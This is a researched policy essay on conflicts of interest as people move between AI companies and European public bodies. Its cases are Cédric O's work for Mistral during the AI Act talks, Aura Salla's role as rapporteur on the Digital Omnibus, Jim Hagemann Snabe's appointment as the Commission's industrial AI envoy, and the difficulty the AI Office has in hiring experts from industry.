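In February 2024, about two months after the deal on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. This embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American companies. People involved in the negotiations had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making many of the same arguments. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

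Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, reported that Microsoft's president had described "some months of work" on the investment, so the companies were already negotiating while Mistral lobbied. Officials who weighed Mistral's arguments about European independence therefore lacked a relevant fact about the company. The overlap doesn't prove that Microsoft directed Mistral, which had its own reasons to want lighter rules. France denied that it had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, and the overlap doesn't contradict that denial, because France could have supported Mistral without knowing about the talks.

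### The shares and the conflict-of-interest claim

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that O's shares had "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". It doesn't say what he paid for them and cites no sale, so the figure is better read as an estimate of the shares' value on paper. Founders often pay very little for their shares because a new company has almost no value. Investors valued Mistral at €5.8 billion in 2024 and at $24 billion by November 2026, so if O has kept his stake, it is probably worth several times the reported figure.

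A large gain does not show that he broke a rule. The stronger objection is that he sat on Borne's committee, advising the government on AI, while he owned part of an AI company and was advising that company on public affairs. Mensch and the members from Google and Meta had commercial interests too, but they were not recent ministers whom HATVP had barred from approaching former colleagues in government. HATVP's opinion does not address whether joining a committee at the government's invitation counts as such an approach.

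Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, raised the matter on 20 December 2023. According to PYMNTS, she accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the AI Act. The record of the Sénat (2023) lists her question under O's membership of the committee and shows that Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, answered for the government. O was still a member in March 2024.

In June 2024, HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, but it has announced no outcome. That July, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) approved his plan to join the board of the digital services company Solocal. In September, its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his new education company. In both opinions, HATVP found no reason to doubt that he had avoided conflicts of interest as a minister. This finding does not clear him over Mistral, because he joined the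 company after leaving office.

HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, told deputies in February 2026 that it does not usually announce when it refers a file to prosecutors (Maïa, in *Réponse de M. Jean Maïa au questionnaire*), so the silence doesn't mean that it dropped the case. He also conceded that its checks on whether people follow its conditions depend mainly on public information and on people's willingness to answer questions.

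At a hearing that month, the deputy Philippe Latombe described O's case without naming him and asked whether the rules suited a sector like AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether HATVP could enforce its conditions, and said a new inspection plan would help. The European Ombudsman made the same criticism of the Commission in 2022. HATVP is independent of the ministries whose former members it checks, but independence alone does not give it the means to find out whom a former minister has called.

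### Why the ban stopped at the French border

Even if perfectly enforced, HATVP's 2022 opinion would have left O free to lobby in Brussels. It lists French ministries, ministers and advisers, but no EU institution. HATVP assesses whether a former minister's new job would compromise the independence of the public body where he served. For O, that body was the French government, and meeting a Commission official or a member of the European Parliament would not normally put its independence at risk.

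The EU's own cooling-off periods did not apply to O, because they cover people who served in the EU institutions and he had represented a member state. He told the 2026 inquiry that he knew how EU negotiations worked because he had closed the talks in Brussels on two major laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Yet he did not need any EU body's approval to work for Mistral, and none could impose a waiting period.

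HATVP's list also omits the president, who is not a member of the government under French law. It does not mention France's representation in Brussels either, so it is unclear whether O could have approached the French attachés negotiating the AI Act.

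## Who has moved from AI companies into the EU institutions?

Cédric O went from government to an AI company. Aura Salla, a Finnish politician, made a similar move and then returned to public office. She worked at the Commission from 2014 to 2020, including a period in the office of Jyrki Katainen, a Finnish vice-president. In May 2020, within three months of leaving, she became head of EU affairs at Facebook, now Meta, while the Commission was still deciding whether to authorise the job. She was already running a lobbying team when the Commission barred her from lobbying former colleagues.

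Salla left Meta in April 2023, when she won a seat in the Finnish parliament. She entered the European Parliament in 2024 and sits with the European People's Party (EPP). No EU rule makes a company lobbyist wait before standing for election, and such a rule would be hard to defend, because voters are entitled to elect a lobbyist. The dispute about Salla is over the work the European Parliament gave her once she was elected.

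### Salla and the Digital Omnibus

In February 2026, the EPP chose Salla as rapporteur on the Digital Omnibus for Parliament's industry committee, ITRE. The Omnibus consists of two proposals, and she handles the one on data, which would amend the EU's main privacy laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the ePrivacy Directive. She is not the rapporteur on the other proposal, which would amend the AI Act. Press coverage can obscure this distinction. For example, The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules* describes the delay to the AI Act and the privacy changes as parts of a single plan.

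The data proposal still matters to AI companies because it would make training models on personal data easier. Meta trains models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe.

In a letter of 25 February, seven watchdogs asked the ITRE coordinators, who speak for their political groups on the committee, to withdraw Salla's appointment as rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) published the letter for Transparency International EU as *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. The watchdogs write that Salla lobbied extensively on privacy rules for Meta, which has since been a leading critic of the GDPR. Meta received seven GDPR fines totalling €2.6 billion over five years. Many of the people Salla managed still lobby members of Parliament, and she met Meta in September 2024 and January 2025.

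A rapporteur must declare on a form whether she is aware of a conflict of interest on her file. Salla did not list her work at Meta on hers, and the seven watchdog groups also complain that Article 3 of Parliament's code of conduct required her to do so. They add that she had previously failed to declare shares in a defence company, which she sold in April 2025 after the news website Follow the Money reported on them.

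Whether Salla broke Article 3 depends on whether a job that ended almost three years earlier can still count as a conflict. The form concerns a particular file, and she had lobbied on the same privacy laws that she would now help to rewrite. The watchdogs do not allege that she has a financial stake in Meta today, so someone could argue that she had nothing to declare, and her time at the company was publicly known. Listing the job would still have been the safer choice. It would have had little downside for her and would have put the issue on record before the committee began work.

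Salla told the Brussels Times that she was "honoured" to be rapporteur and wanted clear, workable rules that supported competitiveness and continued to protect people's rights. Her statement did not address the complaint about the form. The EPP did not comment. There is no public sign that the coordinators withdrew the appointment or that Parliament opened an investigation. The complaint appears to be unresolved, and Parliament has a weak record of enforcing its conduct rules.

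Members of the committee disagreed about whether her past was a disadvantage. Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green, called the appointment "unacceptable" because Meta had spent years fighting the rules that Salla would negotiate. Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian centrist and vice-chair of the committee, said the appointment raised legitimate questions but that "poachers make the best gamekeepers". He added that other members would debate and amend the text.

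A rapporteur writes the first draft of Parliament's position and leads the negotiations on it, and so has more influence than an ordinary member, although Verougstraete is right that a rapporteur cannot pass a law alone. The EPP is the largest group in Parliament and had many other members to choose from. It could have used Salla's knowledge of Meta's tactics without making her rapporteur.

Dóra Dávid, a Hungarian EPP member who also entered Parliament in 2024, had been a lawyer at Meta. Her past raises the same concern to a lesser degree, because she gave the company legal advice and did not run its lobbying in Brussels. As with Salla, it makes sense to check for a conflict when she takes on a particular file.

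### The envoy for industrial AI

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish businessman, as its first special envoy for industrial AI. He advises Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering group. He used to run the software company SAP and sat on an advisory board at Google Cloud. The Commission chooses its own advisers, so it can examine their interests before they start.

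According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, Snabe's mandate covers data centres, semiconductor supply chains, large language models, cloud services and the use of AI across industry. He will also write a report with recommendations. The post is unpaid, and the Commission justified the appointment by saying it lacked immediate access to the same breadth of expertise in-house. His contract runs from 16 June 2026 to 31 March 2027, according to a list of advisers published by the European Commission (2026). Special advisers work about 25 days a year on average.

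Snabe agreed to suspend his seats at Google Cloud and C3.ai, a company that sells AI software to businesses, during his mandate. He kept the Siemens chairmanship, which drew most of the criticism. Siemens had lobbied to take industrial AI out of the AI Act. Companies that want this exemption argue that other EU safety laws already cover products such as machinery, so manufacturers would have to satisfy two sets of rules. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks before the appointment. Kim van Sparrentak, who led the Greens' work on AI in Parliament, complained that "now they get to decide how we are going to integrate AI".

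Snabe has no vote and the Commission can ignore his advice, but his access is exceptional. On 4 September he addressed all 27 commissioners at a private seminar, according to a Politico report cited in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told them to concentrate on using AI to raise productivity, which he said mattered more than racing to build the best models.

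That advice suits Siemens, which sells industrial software. But many others share Snabe's view, and von der Leyen expressed a similar one in her annual speech to Parliament twelve days later. Others disagree, including the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the economist Philippe Aghion, who want Europe to hold 15 per cent of the world's computing power by 2030. A neutral adviser might have told the commissioners the same thing as Snabe, so we can't tell from the advice alone whether his interests shaped it.

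### What the watchdogs object to

On 10 June, Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to revoke the appointment. Their letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), starts with Siemens, which spends at least €3.5 million a year lobbying the EU and regularly meets the Commission.

Snabe had other interests too, according to the watchdogs. He had suspended his seat at C3.ai, but US stock market filings showed that he still owned more than $4 million of its shares. He was also on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and owned a significant amount of its securities. He was a director of Temasek, a Singaporean investment company with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba. The Commission did not mention Bloom Energy or Temasek when it announced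 the appointment.

The shares are the most awkward of these for the Commission. If Snabe skips a C3.ai board meeting, he cannot influence the company's decisions there, but he still gains if EU policy raises the company's share price. The watchdogs cite the Commission's rules on special advisers and the Staff Regulations' rule on personal interests. They attribute the latter to Article 11 but quote Article 11a.

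Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory has said that the appointment "undoubtedly violates" the Commission's ethics rules. The public evidence does not support that certainty, because an adviser with a conflict can sometimes avoid a breach by staying out of the matter, and outsiders do not know what Snabe has agreed to stay out of. The watchdogs have a better argument in the breadth of his mandate, since avoiding data centres, cloud services and industrial software would leave him little to advise on.

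### How the Commission answered

The Commission says it assessed the appointment thoroughly beforehand and found no conflict of interest. At a press briefing on 4 June, its spokesperson Balázs Ujvári promised specific safeguards, including for the period after Snabe leaves the role, but gave no details, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place to prevent* (2026). The next day he cited "data protection reasons" for withholding the details. Cuomo reported in *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (2026) that Snabe would scale back his responsibilities at Siemens without having to resign.

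Journalists at that briefing also asked about Siemens's lobbying. The Commission replied that the AI Act was already in force and that Snabe would work only on innovation, not on legislation or regulation. This is hard to reconcile with his published mandate, which includes contributing to "strategic policy considerations" on how innovation fits with the EU's legislative framework. According to Stanciuc, his team was due to study each sector until December and then draft new policies. Some of those policies may not need legislation, but an adviser who helps decide where Europe should use more AI will have views on which rules hinder that use.

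Forty-one centre-left members of Parliament, led by Brando Benifei, asked the Commission to publish the mandate, the selection procedure, Snabe's declaration of interests and the full conflict assessment (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). In August, the Commission told members it could not release documents from the assessment because of privacy concerns (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*).

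Privacy could justify removing some passages, such as details about Snabe's family, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything. His board seats are public, and US filings disclose his shareholdings. The Commission's website also lists a publication with its advisers' CVs and declarations of honour for 2020 and 2021. A short summary of the matters he must avoid would reveal little about his private life and could help people who meet with him notice a breach.

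### The Ombudsman's inquiry

By September, the Commission had still not answered the watchdogs' June letter. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, now Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry. In *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) announced the inquiry on behalf of one of the complainants. As a modest first step, Anjinho asked the Commission to reply to the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026).

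By 12 November, the case had widened to include the appointment itself. The European Ombudsman now says it concerns the Commission's compliance with the Staff Regulations and its rules on special advisers. The issues she lists are the handling of conflicts of interest and a failure to be proactively transparent. Anjinho has not published a finding.

She may not do so in time to affect the appointment. O'Reilly's inquiry into the Commission's revolving-door decisions took fifteen months, though it covered many more files. If this inquiry takes even half as long from September, Snabe's contract will have ended by the time it finishes. A finding of maladministration could still influence later appointments. Bertuzzi recalls an earlier case, in 2015, when the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for failing to address conflict-of-interest concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who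 became a special adviser to the then President, Jean-Claude Juncker.

### The precedent of Fiona Scott Morton

Political opposition can stop an appointment much faster. In July 2023, the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale, as chief economist of its competition department. She had been a senior antitrust official in the US government and had consulted for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Vestager, then the competition commissioner, defended the choice and said Scott Morton would stay out of cases she had worked on.

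Scott Morton withdrew about a week after the announcement. Macron had questioned why the Commission could not find a European for the job, the leaders of Parliament's main groups had objected, and five commissioners had asked von der Leyen to reconsider. No ethics body had found that she broke a rule. Critics objected to both her nationality and her consulting, so it is unclear whether the consulting alone would have led her to withdraw.

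Snabe's conflict of interest looks worse than Scott Morton's. Her critics worried mostly about past clients, while he still chairs a company with a direct interest in the subject he advises on. The main difference in the Commission's favour is that he is a part-time adviser, whereas she would have been a full-time senior official with influence over individual competition cases. He has also faced weaker opposition. The 41 members who opposed him make up less than 6 per cent of Parliament, and there has been no public revolt by commissioners or a major government.

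### Voters and vetting

Salla and Snabe faced different checks. Finnish voters could take Salla's time at Meta into account, and they can remove her at the next election. She has to declare her interests publicly, and other members can vote down her proposals. However, her political group, rather than voters, chose her to lead on data protection, and most Europeans affected by the GDPR cannot vote for or against her.

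Snabe has no voters to answer to, so the Commission's assessment is the main check on his conflicts of interest. The Commission wanted him for the job, decided that he had no conflict and kept its reasons private. It may have examined his interests carefully, but outsiders cannot verify that. By contrast, watchdogs could see that Salla's declaration was missing and complain about it.

The AI Act sets a stricter test for members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. They must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, a condition that Snabe, as chairman of Siemens, would have difficulty meeting. There is good reason to be strict, because the panel can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, but Snabe probably has more influence on the Commission's overall AI policy than any single panel member.

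### Why the AI Office needs people from AI companies

A ban on recruiting from AI companies would solve the problem of conflicts of interest but leave the AI Office short of expertise, which would be worse. The office has to judge whether developers have tested their models properly and understand their explanations of how the models work. Many of the people with these skills are employed by the companies it supervises. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and it is already under pressure to enforce the AI Act faster. In September, Axel Voss complained that it was too slow, pointing to recent hacks by AI agents.

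Hiring such people has been difficult. The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office in late 2024, and the post was still empty the following summer. It has offered many technical specialists fixed-term jobs as contract staff, whose basic pay at graduate level starts at a little over €4,000 a month before allowances. Leading AI laboratories pay experienced researchers many times as much. EU institutions also normally require staff to be citizens of a member state, which rules out much of the AI workforce in San Francisco and London.

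Public bodies can attract staff from AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and has advertised technical salaries of up to £145,000 a year. However, the institute does not fine companies, so a recruit's ties to a former employer are less of a problem there than at the AI Office.

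The ethics rules add to the difficulty. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI laboratory for the AI Office. Much of her past pay may be in shares of a private company, which she cannot easily sell but may have to give up under the Staff Regulations. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so if the appointing authority bars her from working on her old employer's files, she will miss much of the office's most important work, including the part she knows best. When her contract ends, she will need permission to return to the industry.

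The Commission can buy some of this expertise from contractors instead of hiring staff. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. But contractors can also have conflicts of interest, because a firm that tests models may want AI companies as clients.

A workable arrangement would require the engineer to sell her shares, or to give up control of them if she can't sell. It would also bar her from decisions about her former employer for a fixed period, but let her explain to colleagues how such models work in general. The AI Office could publish these conditions without naming her. They would be stricter than any the Commission has disclosed for Snabe, who has much easier access to its president.
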